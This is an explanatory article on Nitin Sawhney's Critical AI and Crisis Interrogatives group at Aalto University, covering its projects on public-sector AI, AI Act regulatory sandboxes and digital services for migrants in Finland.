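# Nitin Sawhney's Critical AI and Crisis Interrogatives research group at Aalto University

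## What was the group, and what did it mean by critical research on AI?

Nitin Sawhney founded Critical AI and Crisis Interrogatives (CRAI-CIS), a research group at Aalto University in Espoo, next to Helsinki. The group belonged to the university's computer science department, and its members studied artificial intelligence in its social setting. Much of their work concerned public-sector AI, meaning software that uses algorithms or machine learning to advise, sort or decide in state or municipal services. They also studied how people make sense of a crisis such as the COVID-19 pandemic. On its Aalto University home page, *Critical AI and Crisis Interrogatives*, the group placed itself between the computational and social sciences, and its projects drew on law, sociology and linguistics as well as computing.

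### Founding and later history

Sawhney was Professor of Practice at Aalto from 2020 to 2025, according to the staff profile *Nitin Sawhney* from Uniarts Helsinki (the University of the Arts Helsinki), where Sawhney is now a visiting researcher. Before Aalto, Sawhney completed a doctorate at the MIT Media Lab in 2003, worked on wearable computers, audio interfaces and technology start-ups, taught at MIT and The New School in New York, and made documentary films in Gaza and Guatemala. A Uniarts Helsinki interview, also titled *Nitin Sawhney*, adds that from 2006 Sawhney organised workshops in Palestinian refugee camps, where young people used mapping, photography, theatre and film to tell their own stories. Sawhney continued this way of working in the research in Finland.

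The group's founding date is unclear. Aalto University's *For many people, it's always been a crisis* recounts how some Aalto researchers and students began meeting online in September 2020 to talk about the pandemic and other crises, under the name Crisis Interrogatives. Sawhney had some connection with them, since Aalto University's *Media coverage* lists that article, from April 2021, under Sawhney's name. Given the shared name, the research group probably grew partly out of these meetings, though nobody seems to have recorded this. By 27 October 2021, CRAI-CIS existed under its full name, with Sawhney as leader, and was opening its first season of seminars, whose programme is listed in Aalto University's *Fall 2021* (2021).

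The group also grew out of Sawhney's teaching. In his course Critical AI and Data Justice in Society, students chose algorithmic services from public providers and examined the ethics of each. In the summer of 2021, the City of Helsinki and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society hosted a policy clinic that took these cases further and worked on oversight of AI in the city's vocational education. The project Civic Agency in AI followed in January 2022. Henriette, a former Aalto colleague who managed the ETHOS Lab at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that Sawhney told the lab all three of the group's main projects had begun as teaching exercises.

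Sawhney left Aalto in 2025, but the research continued. At Aalto, Professor Petri Vuorimaa leads Civic Agency in AI, and Professor Tom Bäckström holds the lead grant for Trust-M, a project on digital services for migrants. It is unclear whether CRAI-CIS still exists under its name. Aalto University's current project page, *Civic Agency in AI*, lists the team and funding history but does not mention the group. The most recent dated seminar in FCAI's *CRAI-CIS Seminar* (2024) took place in November 2024. The group's own site still lists Sawhney as leader, and there is no record of a closure or a new leader. The projects probably outlived the group as a working unit, but this is a guess based on the lack of records.

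### What "critical" meant

In the social sciences, "critical" describes research that examines power, including whose interests a system serves, who is harmed by its mistakes, and who can contest it. The word does not mean hostile. An engineer testing a chatbot for benefit claimants would ask how often its answers are right. A critical researcher would also ask who chose to replace the telephone line with it, and what happens to a claimant who gets a wrong answer.

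Sawhney argued in FCAI's *Opening the echo chamber* that computer science contributes to changes ranging from climate to surveillance, and that computer scientists who do not think critically about those changes do their field a disservice. Antti Rannisto, a doctoral researcher in the group, held that nobody can separate a technology from how people use it and live with it. These views do not amount to a precise method, and the wider field has not settled on one. In September 2026 Schjøtt, Thylstrup and Ravn convened a conference panel on what "critical" refers to in "Critical AI Studies".

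Some Finnish libraries use algorithms to recommend books. In Aalto University's *Participatory research to improve artificial intelligence based public sector services*, the announcement that launched Civic Agency in AI, Sawhney pointed out that a borrowing history also invites guesses about the borrower. In his hypothetical example, someone researching terrorism borrows books on the subject, and a person with access to the records might conclude that the borrower is a terrorist. Testing the accuracy of the recommendations would miss this danger, because it comes from who else can read the data and what they infer from it. The borrower could not correct an inference without knowing that someone had drawn it.

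The group uses "civic agency" to mean the ability to understand, question and influence the public systems that affect one's life, which such a borrower lacks. People may have part of this ability without the rest. For example, a borrower may understand that the library keeps a history but have nobody to complain to, or have a legal right to complain but not know that an algorithm was involved. In the grant application, which Kone Foundation's *Citizen Agency in AI* summarises, Sawhney's team therefore planned to study the values built into public services, how much citizens understood, and how much influence they felt they had. The team then planned to help citizens engage critically with the services and to change how public bodies design them. Changing the design is by far the hardest of these aims, because it depends on public bodies that the researchers do not control.

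The group mainly used participatory design, which means designing a system together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. The approach goes back to Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers and trade unions worked out how employees could have a say in the computers being introduced at their workplaces. Its defenders held that technology should serve workers rather than the reverse. They also made the practical argument that employees know their own jobs better than an outside designer does, and that people resist a new system less when they have some influence over it.

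The method is harder to apply to public services. Scandinavian workers had unions behind them, but people applying for housing benefit and newly arrived migrants have nothing comparable, and a city can hold a workshop and then buy the software it had already chosen. Members of the project told the Kone Foundation that public bodies hesitate to involve citizens in design work, and that fear for their reputation can lead them to keep transparency to a minimum. They responded by working closely with those bodies, through experiments and workshops, rather than criticising them from outside. This gives researchers access, but it also makes them dependent on the goodwill of the organisations they study. The work is therefore better judged by whether a service changed afterwards than by whether a workshop took place.

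This is why a computer science department would want social scientists. A programmer can measure how often a welfare chatbot errs, but a lawyer has to work out whether a claimant who relied on a bad answer has a remedy, and someone has to observe the office to learn whether the staff notice the errors. When Civic Agency in AI launched, the work was divided along these lines. Kaisla Kajava led the linguistic analysis of how officials, companies and journalists talk about algorithms, on the view that such talk shapes what people believe AI can do. Karolina Drobotowicz led the workshops with citizens and civil servants. Bruna de Castro e Silva, a legal researcher at Tampere University, worked with them on the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, and stressed that algorithmic decisions often do the most harm to people who are already disadvantaged.

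On the visit to Copenhagen, group member Minttu Tikka compared joint work to a symphony and said it was difficult to connect one's own discipline to others without losing it.

The group did not oppose the market or building things. At the launch, Sawhney described regulation as an opportunity, because Finns would have an edge over competitors elsewhere if they could show that their public software was explainable and accountable. Start-ups in the United States were already selling transparency tools, but Sawhney argued that companies should not be the only ones doing this work.

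### Sawhney's views on AI

The Uniarts interview is the fullest statement of Sawhney's general views on AI. Sawhney has always seen AI as one tool among others, and says the technology itself is less interesting than what humans and machines could do together. Sawhney would rather start from a social injustice or an ecological crisis and then ask which tools help. Two uses Sawhney likes are composing music with an AI partner and supporting human counsellors.

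Sawhney is much less favourable toward large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The complaints include bias, disinformation, breaches of privacy and copyright, and the ecological burden. Sawhney also objects that a handful of large technology companies control the data and infrastructure, which weakens civil society's ability to oversee them democratically. Sawhney does not use commercial language models or chatbots for research, teaching or private purposes, and remarks that colleagues use them without question.

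Calling AI just a tool conflicts slightly with refusing to use its best-known version, but ownership seems to reconcile the two positions. The objection is not to the technique itself, since Sawhney's team did look at knowledge graphs, which store information as a network of things and the relations between them, as a way to make the output of language models easier to explain and trust. These views are more convictions than findings. The only research Sawhney cites is an MIT study of young students using ChatGPT, as evidence that AI can weaken critical thinking.

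The abstention was not a rule for everyone. Researchers on the Civic Agency in AI project ran a workshop on language models in the public sector in September 2024, and Aalto University lists a 2026 article by Marta Choroszewicz and Rannisto on a generative AI tool for decision support among the project's output. The interview contains nothing on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) or on humans losing control of AI.

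### Projects and money

Three projects made up most of the group's work. Reconstructing Crisis Narratives studied the accounts that many speakers build up in public of what a crisis is, who caused it and what to do about it. According to HIIT's *Nitin Sawhney receives an Academy of Finland grant*, Sawhney ran the project with Jonas Sivelä of the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare (THL), on a three-year grant from the Academy of Finland (now called the Research Council of Finland in English) under a special call for crisis preparedness. Civic Agency in AI (CAAI) covers public-sector AI and its regulation. In Trust-M, a consortium of universities works with the City of Espoo on digital services for migrants.

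| Project | Funders | Dates | Partners | Now in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing Crisis Narratives | Research Council of Finland | 2020–2024 | THL, University of Helsinki | Project over |
| Civic Agency in AI | Kone Foundation, €326,500 | January 2022 – December 2025 | Tampere University, Kela (the social insurance institution) | Petri Vuorimaa |
| | Research Council of Finland, €500,000 | September 2023 – August 2027 | | |
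| Trust-M | Strategic Research Council, €557,609 to the lead team at Aalto | 2022–2025 | City of Espoo; universities of Helsinki, Tampere and Vaasa | Tom Bäckström |
| | Strategic Research Council, €559,563 to the lead team at Aalto | 2025–2028 | | |

The national research register, Research.fi, lists 500,000 euros for both Vuorimaa and Sawhney under a single decision number for *Civic Agency in AI*. It repeats a sum in the same way for Bäckström and Sawhney under *Designing Inclusive & Trustworthy Digital Public Services for Migrants in Finland*. Each pair is almost certainly one grant that changed hands, so adding the two figures would be a mistake. The other teams in Trust-M shared about 2.4 million euros more in the first funding period, which makes it by far the largest of the three projects. For the second period, Trust-M's *Creating Trustworthy and Inclusive Digital Public Services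 for Migrants in Finland* describes a shift towards sharing what the researchers have already learned. The dates of the crisis project come from *Kriisistä kertovien tarinoiden rekonstruktio luotettavan tiedotuksen ja yhteistoiminnan suunnittelun tueksi* in the register's Finnish edition, Tiedejatutkimus.fi.

Aalto University's *Projects* lists the group's smaller projects. One explored playful ways to teach young learners how algorithms work and how to question them. Another, with the Google Brain research team, concerned AI models that could create music with human musicians. Google is one of the large companies that dominate the field, so the group's practice was more flexible than Sawhney's later remarks might suggest. The group also worked with the University of Helsinki to examine what AI-made disinformation means for journalists and fact-checkers.

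### The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence

The group's most public activity was its seminar, supported by the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) and the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology. Aalto coordinates FCAI, a research community it set up with the University of Helsinki and the state research centre VTT. The first season, in autumn 2021, had four talks two weeks apart, on human rights, designing AI with children, ethics and human cognition, and the "magic" that social media analysts attach to data. From 2022 the seminars were monthly.

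Aalto University's *Critical AI & Crisis Interrogatives (CRAI-CIS) Seminar* lists later speakers from well beyond the group's own circle. Virginia Dignum of Umeå University talked about putting the principles of responsible AI into practice, and the sociologist Massimo Airoldi talked about algorithms and inequality. The seminar also had technical speakers, with Ivan Habernal talking about language processing that protects privacy and Michel Beaudouin-Lafon about theory in human-computer interaction.

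Sawhney wanted visitors to stay on campus, meet staff and students, and influence how computer scientists thought about their work. He may have had only limited success. Ana Paula Gonzalez Torres, a doctoral researcher in the group and one of the seminar's hosts, admitted that some computer scientists saw titles such as "Machine Habitus", decided the talk had nothing to do with algorithms or optimisation, and did not come.

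Within FCAI, Sawhney belonged to the AI in Society research programme and helped to coordinate a special interest group on AI and children. Petri Ylikoski, a professor of science and technology studies in Helsinki, coordinates the programme. Its subjects include the unintended consequences of AI, accountability and the political economy of data, according to FCAI's *Research Program 7 (R7)*. It is one of seven programmes, and most of the others develop technical methods, from probabilistic modelling to deep learning, so social research was a recognised but small part of FCAI.

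That place may not last, because FCAI's second term as a "flagship", a status that brings funding from the Research Council, ends with 2026. The Research Council (Suomen Akatemia, 2026) has chosen six new flagships, and Aalto will coordinate the one on AI, called FCAI-X. Aalto University's November announcement, *Aalto koordinoi tekoälyn tutkimuksen lippulaivaa ja on mukana neljässä muussa hankkeessa* (2026), describes FCAI-X as a developer of new AI methods. It is unclear whether research on society will continue there, since the old FCAI also focused mainly on methods but had a programme on society.

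## What did the group find about AI in Finnish public services?

The researchers in Civic Agency in AI (CAAI) wanted to know how officials, companies and residents understand public-sector AI, who influences it, and what the European Union's AI Act would change. Aalto University divides the work into four areas: the language people use about AI and its governance, participatory design, the AI Act and the tools for applying it, and how trust and disputes over values develop when a welfare state adopts an uncertain technology. The project, now led by Petri Vuorimaa, has received 826,500 euros in total from the Kone Foundation and the Research Council.

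### Ten people who make public AI

The project began with in-depth interviews of ten people who managed, developed or designed services that use AI. Drobotowicz, Truong and colleagues (2023) report these interviews in *Practitioners’ Perspectives on Inclusion and Civic Empowerment in Finnish Public Sector AI*. The interviewees worked in three large public organisations, in municipal services, taxes and social insurance.

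These practitioners understood inclusion as accessibility, meaning that everybody can use the service. This standard is demanding for a tax office, which has to serve blind people and people who read little Finnish. But it applies only to the finished service, so a benefit form can meet it by working perfectly with a screen reader and still contain the wrong questions.

They understood civic empowerment as transparency about what the institution does, citizen participation in shaping services, and services that are easier to use. An office can shorten a form without giving up any control, but residents who help to shape a service may want something the office had not planned. An organisation could therefore report progress on empowerment for years without letting citizens decide anything. The researchers concluded that the public sector had only begun to discuss either idea.

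They also described two cultures among practitioners, "expert" and "risk-averse", that may hold participation back. *Engaging civil society in designing public sector AI*, a companion paper by Drobotowicz, Sekar and Truong (2023), defines them most clearly. In an expert culture, practitioners stress their own expertise in contrast to the people the service affects. This probably holds participation back by delaying it, because staff who think the hard questions are technical will settle those first and invite residents once there is something to show. By then residents can comment on the wording of a chatbot's answers, but it is too late to ask whether the office needs a chatbot. Something like this happened in the work on AI for Helsinki's schools that grew out of Sawhney's course. Technical experts alone came up with the main ideas, and the people who would be affected joined at the late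 prototype stage.

In a risk-averse culture, staff avoid sharing information about new or planned services because they fear damaging their reputation and losing citizens' trust, so the public can't object to plans it hasn't heard about. This habit may also reinforce itself, because if people first hear of a system when it goes wrong, the resulting criticism will convince staff that publicity is dangerous.

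Drobotowicz, Sekar and Truong suggest remedies for both. Interviewees could lead the conversation with their own stories, and residents and officials could map a problem together before anyone proposes a service. Residents could also help write what an office tells the public about its plans. The three admit that none of this makes up for a lack of staff and money.

That admission matters for the interview study too, because an office with no time or budget would also invite residents late and tell them little, whatever its culture. Ten interviews can show that certain attitudes exist and how practitioners reason, but not how common the attitudes are. With an average of three or so people per organisation, they also cannot establish that the tax office is more secretive than the city. No one tested whether citizens had more influence in open offices than in closed ones. The two cultures are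 a plausible hypothesis from a small field. A European survey of the time had recorded only 34 uses of AI in the whole Finnish public sector.

### What members of the public wanted

In autumn 2025 Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, and the software company Reaktor held an online discussion about AI in public services. Nearly 6,500 people took part, and they could propose statements and vote on those of others. Ninety-six percent of votes supported a statement that people should have the right to know what information AI has collected about them, where it comes from and where it is stored, and 92% opposed a statement that political decision-makers know enough about AI and its effects. These two statements each drew a little over 2,000 votes.

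The first result conflicts with a risk-averse culture. Practitioners kept quiet partly to protect citizens' trust, while the people in this discussion wanted to be told more. The second is a weaker criticism of the expert culture than it looks, because participants were judging politicians, and the ten practitioners were not politicians. Many people who doubt that their minister understands AI would be happy to leave the matter to engineers.

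The percentages should be read with some care. Sitra posted invitations to 10,000 randomly chosen Finns, but recipients chose whether to take part, so those with strong views or an interest in technology may well have been over-represented. It is also hard to vote against a right to know about one's own data. Sitra points out that it did not define AI in detail for participants, so some probably had chatbots in mind and others whole government IT systems. In their editorial, *Fostering the Socially and Ecologically Sustainable Digitalisation of Welfare States*, Saikkonen and Choroszewicz (2025) add that trust in institutions is generally high in the Nordic countries but not always among vulnerable citizens. An online discussion is likely to miss many of them. In the same issue, the CAAI researcher Antti Rannisto and Fanny Vainionpää ask what it would take to keep that trust once algorithms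 are part of the welfare system.

Sitra and Reaktor turned the discussion into a rulebook for language models in public services, with sample instructions for a model to protect privacy and leave decisions to people. Marko Aalto of Reaktor conceded that such instructions meet only part of the need, and that controlling which data and tools an AI system can access is more effective. Such a rulebook also applies after an office has decided to use a language model. Participants, as CAAI uses the term, would also have a say in that decision.

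### The tool that nobody stopped

Rannisto and Marta Choroszewicz, a senior researcher at the University of Eastern Finland, spent nearly a year and a half watching a team in one Finnish public organisation build a tool based on a large language model. The team wanted the tool to help claims specialists, who handle benefit applications, by finding the right rule for them in guidance that is scattered, vast and always changing.

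Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2026) report in *AI innovation at the boundaries* that the tool lacked accuracy, precision and consistency, yet the project moved on from one round of tests to the next. They identified nine justifications that kept it going. Five concerned the tool itself, and the University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration* lists them as efficiency, cost savings, employees' well-being, fairness and desirability. The other four defended the team's way of working, presenting speed, boldness and experiment as virtues and setbacks as normal. Efficiency, well-being and fairness were especially persuasive in combination, because in a Nordic welfare state an objection to the tool could sound like an objection to all three.

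When the results disappointed, the team looked for possible causes outside the tool, such as specialists who lacked training, poor prompts, or documents in the wrong format. *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) explains that the model's opacity made this easier, because people who can't tell why a system fails can't easily decide what would be a good enough reason to stop. The team also expected better language models from outside to solve the problem, but this expectation proved wrong several times during the fieldwork.

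The hope had some basis, though, because a tool that failed then might pass today. Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2024), in *Boundary work and justification practices around GenAI in the Finnish public sector*, were already presenting a year of observations in July 2024, so much of what they saw involved models that are now far out of date. The study is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do for claims work in late 2026, but better evidence about how the organisation made decisions. Nobody there seems to have settled in advance which result would end the project, and a team in that position will carry on whether the next model is good or bad. It is unclear how typical this is, because the researchers followed a single project and had no abandoned one to compare it with.

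For the same reason, it would be unfair to assume the findings describe Kela, the social insurance institution. CAAI collected data with Kela, and CAAI's privacy notice provides for passing some of that data to Kela for later research, but the published accounts of the tool do not name the organisation. Kela's own list of AI uses includes a transcription tool, a language model that sorts customer feedback, and machine translation of documents, which a person always checks.

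Claims specialists had little authority over the tool in Choroszewicz and Rannisto's study. For *Automate, Assist, Avoid*, Drobotowicz, Ylipulli and colleagues (2026) asked caseworkers, who do similar work, to explain how a decision is made at a Finnish public institution, also unnamed. They then looked at which steps a language model could help with. They argue that "decision-making" is too broad a category, because deciding a claim includes tasks as different as reading a foreign medical certificate, finding the current guideline and judging whether a family's circumstances justify an exception, and a model may suit only some of them.

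According to the Kone Foundation's summary of the project's final report, caseworkers found the most meaning in using their discretion to fit the law to a complicated life, and they did not want algorithms to compromise that. They welcomed help with translation and with searching scattered documents. The team had designed its failed tool for such searches but could not make it reliable. The staff's interest in this help complicates any case against AI in benefit offices that rests on the tool's failure.

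Caseworkers know better than anyone how a claim moves through the office, but their preferences are a weaker guide to what is good for claimants. Claimants might prefer a faster or more uniform decision to one that the caseworker found meaningful to make. The study was about the caseworkers' view, so it cannot settle which decisions are better for claimants. The work continues, and Aalto University's page *Karolina Maria Drobotowicz* still lists Drobotowicz as a doctoral researcher.

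### The language of EU reports on AI

Kaisla Kajava studied how wording affects who gets blamed. For *Language of algorithms*, Kajava and Sawhney (2023) collected 20 reports, totaling nearly 1,300 pages, that the European Commission's AI Watch service published in 2020 and 2021. These reports present expert knowledge to policymakers, so their phrases can spread widely.

The two used software that analyzes grammar to find sentences with "AI" as the subject, then looked at the verbs. In the reports, AI provides, improves, helps, creates, protects and threatens. One sentence reads, "AI has contributed to countering the current COVID-19 pandemic." Strictly speaking, people did that by developing AI, paying for it and using it. "AI" stands in for all of them, a substitution linguists call metonymy. If the sentence mentions the people, a reader can ask who they were, what they spent and whether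 it helped. Similarly, if a benefit office writes "the agency rejected the claim using software it bought" instead of "the algorithm rejected the claim", the claimant knows whom to complain to.

Metaphors have a similar effect on policy. The reports often describe AI as a force that transforms the labour market, which implies that governments can prepare for it but not control it. They also describe AI adoption as a race, which makes a European city that takes a year to consult its residents seem to be losing, even if the consultation leads to a better service.

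It is hard to say how much harm this does. People use this kind of shorthand all the time, and those who hear that vaccines save lives still know that nurses give them. Kajava and Sawhney analysed texts and did not test readers, so they show that the habit exists in these reports but not whether it misleads anyone. They also wanted to turn discussion away from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, because it seemed a distant scenario. That judgement looks worse now that AI systems carry out long tasks with little supervision, which also makes it more accurate to use AI as the subject of a sentence than it was in 2023. But someone still decides to use such a system, so the advice to name that person is still sound.

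For the same chapter, the two ran keyword counts on about 300 English-language responses to the proposed AI Act that organisations sent to the Commission between April and August 2021. Businesses and their associations were the largest group. Their most prominent words concerned the definition of AI, requirements and compliance, while universities and research institutes wrote more about trustworthiness, harm to people, human rights and democracy. These counts show which topics respondents raised but give little indication of who wanted a stricter law. The project later added policy documents, company communications and news to the collection and made it openly available.

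### Regulatory sandboxes

The AI Act these organisations were arguing over treats many systems that affect access to public benefits as "high-risk". Providers of these systems must manage their risks, use suitable data, document and log what the systems do, and make sure that people can oversee them. An office may agree with these requirements but not know what counts as adequate human oversight of its own software. Regulatory sandboxes are meant to help by letting providers develop and test new AI systems under a regulator's supervision before putting them on the market or into service.

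In 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating over three versions of the Act, Ana Paula Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney worked out how a public body could use one. Suppose an agency wants software that helps staff to assess housing benefit claims. In outline, the process would run as follows:

1. The agency applies, and the supervising authority decides whether to admit it.
2. Both agree on a plan that sets out which legal requirements they will test, what they will measure, how long the test will last and what happens if a claimant suffers harm.
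3. They establish which other laws apply. The sandbox offers guidance, and no general exemption from the AI Act.
4. The agency tries the software on a limited number of real claims, with the claimants' consent. Staff must be able to disregard or reverse anything it recommends.
5. The authority follows the test and can suspend or end it if a serious risk appears and nobody can reduce it.
6. The parties report what they learned, and the agency can use the results when it has to show that the software meets the Act's requirements.

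The second step would have given the team with the guidance tool what it seems to have lacked, a standard agreed in advance.

A sandbox lasts for a limited period, but developers may change a machine-learning system every week, and its accuracy can drift as the claims change. Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney therefore combined the sandbox with MLOps (machine learning operations), a set of practices for continuously updating and monitoring such systems. Each new version has a record of its data, its test results and the reasons for the change. If accuracy falls below the agreed threshold, the system alerts people, who decide whether to correct it. The regulator would have access to these records throughout, without waiting for a final report. Claimants and civil society groups would have channels for feedback, and could join at the start, when the agency is still deciding what the service should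 be.

In theory, this addresses the expert culture, but it is easier to give people logs than influence. Claimants would have little use for a stream of accuracy figures without help interpreting them, and the regulator and the agency would still make the main decisions.

Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney raised several objections themselves. Sandboxes cost money, and one company paid 100,000 euros to take part in a seven-month test of a delivery robot. Participants remain liable for harm to third parties. Some legal scholars see sandboxes as old technocratic tools in a new place. The public may also take a completed test as an endorsement, although a system can still fail once thousands of people use it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) adds a World Bank warning, based on sandboxes in finance, that extra administration and a lack of resources can outweigh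 the benefits. That seems the most serious problem for a small municipality, because the offices that most need a regulator's advice are likely to have the fewest staff available to seek it.

The framework was a proposal. Its creators planned to try it out with public bodies, but the Kone Foundation's summary of the final report mentions only exploring sandboxes and asking how civil society could play a larger part.

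The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and, as first adopted, required each member state to have at least one sandbox operating by 2 August 2026. In late May 2026, The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) described that deadline as approaching and reported critics' concern about whether sandboxes would be effective. It is unclear how far Finland has progressed with its own sandbox, or whether a Finnish benefit agency could yet test a tool there.

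## Can AI services for migrants be designed with migrants?

Finnish authorities increasingly deal with people online, which works best for residents who can navigate the services and trust the officials who run them. Trust-M studies people who may find one or both difficult. A newcomer may not know which office handles day care, may struggle to read the page that explains it, and may come from a country where people avoid dealing with the state.

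Espoo had practical reasons to take part. According to Aalto University's *New AI research project investigates migrant trust and inclusive digital public services*, foreign-language speakers made up 4% of the city's residents in 2000 and 20% in 2022. Their unemployment rate was nearly two and a half times that of Finnish citizens, while many local companies could not find enough workers. These figures help explain the city's interest, but they are weaker evidence of what a clearer website could achieve, because confusing services are only one obstacle to finding a job.

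Sawhney led the consortium at first and promised a pilot of a conversational AI system that would help migrants find information and deal with officials. Thomas Olsson of Tampere University said the researchers planned to develop ideas and prototypes for others to use, rather than release a product in app stores. Tom Bäckström, who previously researched privacy in audio technology, now leads the consortium. For the second funding period, which ends in autumn 2028, Research.fi lists the largest grant, about 625,000 euros, under the University of Helsinki. Much of the recent work comes from partner universities.

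### AI in a counselling meeting

*Enhancing Conversations in Migrant Counseling Services* (Truong, Lee and Sawhney, 2024) examines how migrants in Finland get guidance and what AI could add to it. It covers difficulties in counselling and people's "mental models", or how each person pictures the system working. For example, an adviser may think about which office is responsible while the client thinks about getting a job by spring, and both may leave believing they understood each other.

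Migrants relied on other migrants as well as advisers, and the advisers often had to consult specialists, so the knowledge a client needs is spread across several people. The researchers proposed that AI could summarise the main points of a conversation, help adviser and client build a visual account of the situation together, and pass on what advisers, specialists and migrants have learned from one another.

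In a blog post for the project, *Navigating the Complex Landscape of Conversational AI*, Lucy Truong describes how the researchers used walkthroughs and role-play to find out what people needed and where conversations broke down. They wanted to support advisers, she explains, because chatbots handle complicated cases badly. Their proposed system would follow a conversation, suggest relevant services to the adviser in real time, and give the client a record.

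Suppose a woman with a two-year-old son has just moved to Espoo and asks an adviser how to start a Finnish course. With her consent, software transcribes the meeting. When she mentions her son, it suggests a page on day care and another on starting school, and the adviser ignores the second. As they draw a timeline of what she has to do, she says a friend told her to find a day-care place before applying for the course. The adviser isn't sure, asks a colleague who knows the courses, and adds the answer to the timeline. Other advisers could reuse that answer. After the meeting, the software drafts a summary in Finnish and in the client's own language.

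The adviser now has to check every date, office and document in the draft, and whether "you can apply for a place" has become "you will get a place". A fluent summary with one wrong deadline is worse than a garbled one, because the client will probably act on it. If the adviser can't read the translated version, someone else has to check it. In a statement for the consortium on a planned law, Bäckström (2026) used this kind of summary as an example of AI that works well with human supervision, but warned that people easily become less careful once checking is routine.

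The record of a conversation may include a client's debts or violence at home, and Truong also wanted to use the conversations to train future AI. At the project's launch, Sara Elo Dean of IBM, a project partner, said that data should belong to whoever created it. By that principle, the city would need the client's permission to reuse the conversation, but people who depend on an adviser's help cannot easily refuse.

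The study was exploratory, and its proposals still need a trial that compares meetings with and without the tools. The researchers also learned about migrants' difficulties partly from the advisers, who know a great deal about the migrants they meet but much less about those who never come to them.

### Plenty of information, badly organised

In late February 2026 the consortium presented preliminary findings at an event with the city. The main finding, according to Aalto University's *How trust in digital public services is being built together with migrants*, was that information about public services is plentiful but fragmented. The researchers compared a good system to a library, but newcomers in Espoo have to find the right pages without a librarian and then judge which are reliable, current and relevant to them. Olsson and the doctoral researchers Amir Pakpour and Rūta Šerpytytė, all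 at Tampere, stressed that information is accessible only if people can find what fits their situation, so another website would not solve the problem.

Zahra Hosseini of the University of Helsinki found in an interview study that many migrants use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for everyday needs, but that there seems to be demand for chatbots authorised by public services. There is a good legal reason to want one, because Finnish courts have held that wrong advice from an authority can create a legitimate expectation, so the law may protect a client who relied on it. Someone misled by ChatGPT about a deadline has no such claim against the office. But people may check an official chatbot's answers less carefully, and if it draws on the same disordered pages, it could repeat outdated advice in the city's name.

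Hosseini and Tupasela (2025), in *Inclusive AI-Based Chatbots for Public Services in Finland*, propose going further and turning chatbots into mentors that guide people step by step and improve their digital skills. They base this on constructivism, a theory that people build knowledge through experience. Their argument is more convincing for someone applying for a course, who may welcome a lesson in how the system works, than for someone who needs the address of a place to sleep tonight.

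Other partners doubted that better answers would be enough. Johanna Ylipulli and Nils Ehrenberg of the University of Vaasa argued that public services should support people over time, and that focusing on quick transactions can leave people feeling alone. Aaro Tupasela and Sanna Wong-Toropainen, both at Helsinki, observed that giving users more control often shifts responsibility and risk onto them. For example, a consent box that gives newcomers a choice also makes them responsible for understanding it.

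Hosseini, Pakpour and Olsson found that trust in public services was associated with inclusion and a sense of belonging. The influence could run either way, since people who feel at home may trust the authorities more, and being treated well by an office may make people feel more at home. If belonging comes first, even an excellent chatbot will do little to build trust. All these findings were published after Sawhney left Aalto, although some of the fieldwork probably began earlier.

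### Knowledge graphs

The knowledge graphs that interested Sawhney's team usually store each fact as a "triple", such as *Finnish course – requires – application form*. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) describes how a language model can build such a graph from text in three steps. The model first extracts statements. It then splits those that combine several facts, so "parents and students can apply" would become two. Finally, it identifies the concept behind each expression, so it could recognise that "day care" and "nursery" mean the same service.

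Researchers usually judge such extraction by precision, the share of extracted facts that are correct, and recall, the share of the facts in the text that the model found. If a leaflet contains ten facts and the model extracts eight, six of them correctly, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. A client would get false information if precision were low, and might miss an exception that applies to her if recall were low. A more cautious model often makes fewer mistakes but misses more facts. The team's work dates from 2024, so it involved language models that are now far out of date.

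The graph complements a chatbot because the chatbot can process questions in everyday language, while the graph can supply facts that an official can inspect and correct one at a time. If two city pages give different deadlines, the graph can also show the conflict, but someone at the city still has to decide which deadline is right.

### Who takes part, and who decides

Trust-M's clearest example of design with migrants is a set of postcards with key information about services. They came from workshops in Espoo where people with migrant backgrounds designed communication material for new residents. The cards are a sensible response to fragmented information and may well help more people than a chatbot would. But the participants were deciding how the city should present its services. There is no sign that migrants have made a much bigger decision, such as whether to replace a service desk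 with software. The practitioners interviewed for Civic Agency in AI worked in organisations that also tended to invite people after making the main choices.

Who comes to the workshop also matters. In *Equitable and Inclusive PD for Public Services*, Varanasi, Šerpytytė and Saad-Sulonen (2026) critically reviewed three ways of involving migrants in a Finnish municipality: working with a co-researcher from a migrant community, holding workshops with representatives of organisations, and designing more directly with migrants. Each has an obvious weakness. A co-researcher can reach people a university can't, but nobody can speak for every migrant in a city. Representatives of organisations are easier to gather and know many cases, but they may have interests of their own. Working directly with migrants avoids intermediaries but probably favours people with free time, confidence and a language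 in common with the researchers.

Varanasi and colleagues complain that researchers rarely report in detail how they engage marginalised communities, which makes it hard for others to learn from their mistakes. They add that immigrants in Nordic countries have more restricted rights and access to services than citizens, and face processes that are sometimes complicated on purpose. A workshop can't simplify a deliberately complicated process unless the people responsible for it agree to change it.

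Better methods alone are therefore unlikely to be enough. Dahl-Jørgensen and Aasback, who研究 Norwegian welfare services, note in *The role of contextual conditions in systems development* that a gap remains between advice on citizen participation and practice, despite established design standards. They examine the conditions under which public bodies develop systems. In *Frictions and constraints of institutioning*, Varanasi, Šerpytytė and Olsson (2026) describe a related difficulty in a Finnish municipality, where a diverse and changing population makes participation both more necessary and harder to organise. By the time a city launches a service, the people who helped design it may have moved away or no longer need it.

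One response is to make participation permanent. *Department of Belonging* (2025), a workshop that drew on work with migrants, invited participants to imagine lasting municipal structures for it. The workshop used speculative design, which means inventing possible futures to provoke discussion about the present. This can help people think beyond the current year's budget, but a city can praise their ideas without funding them.

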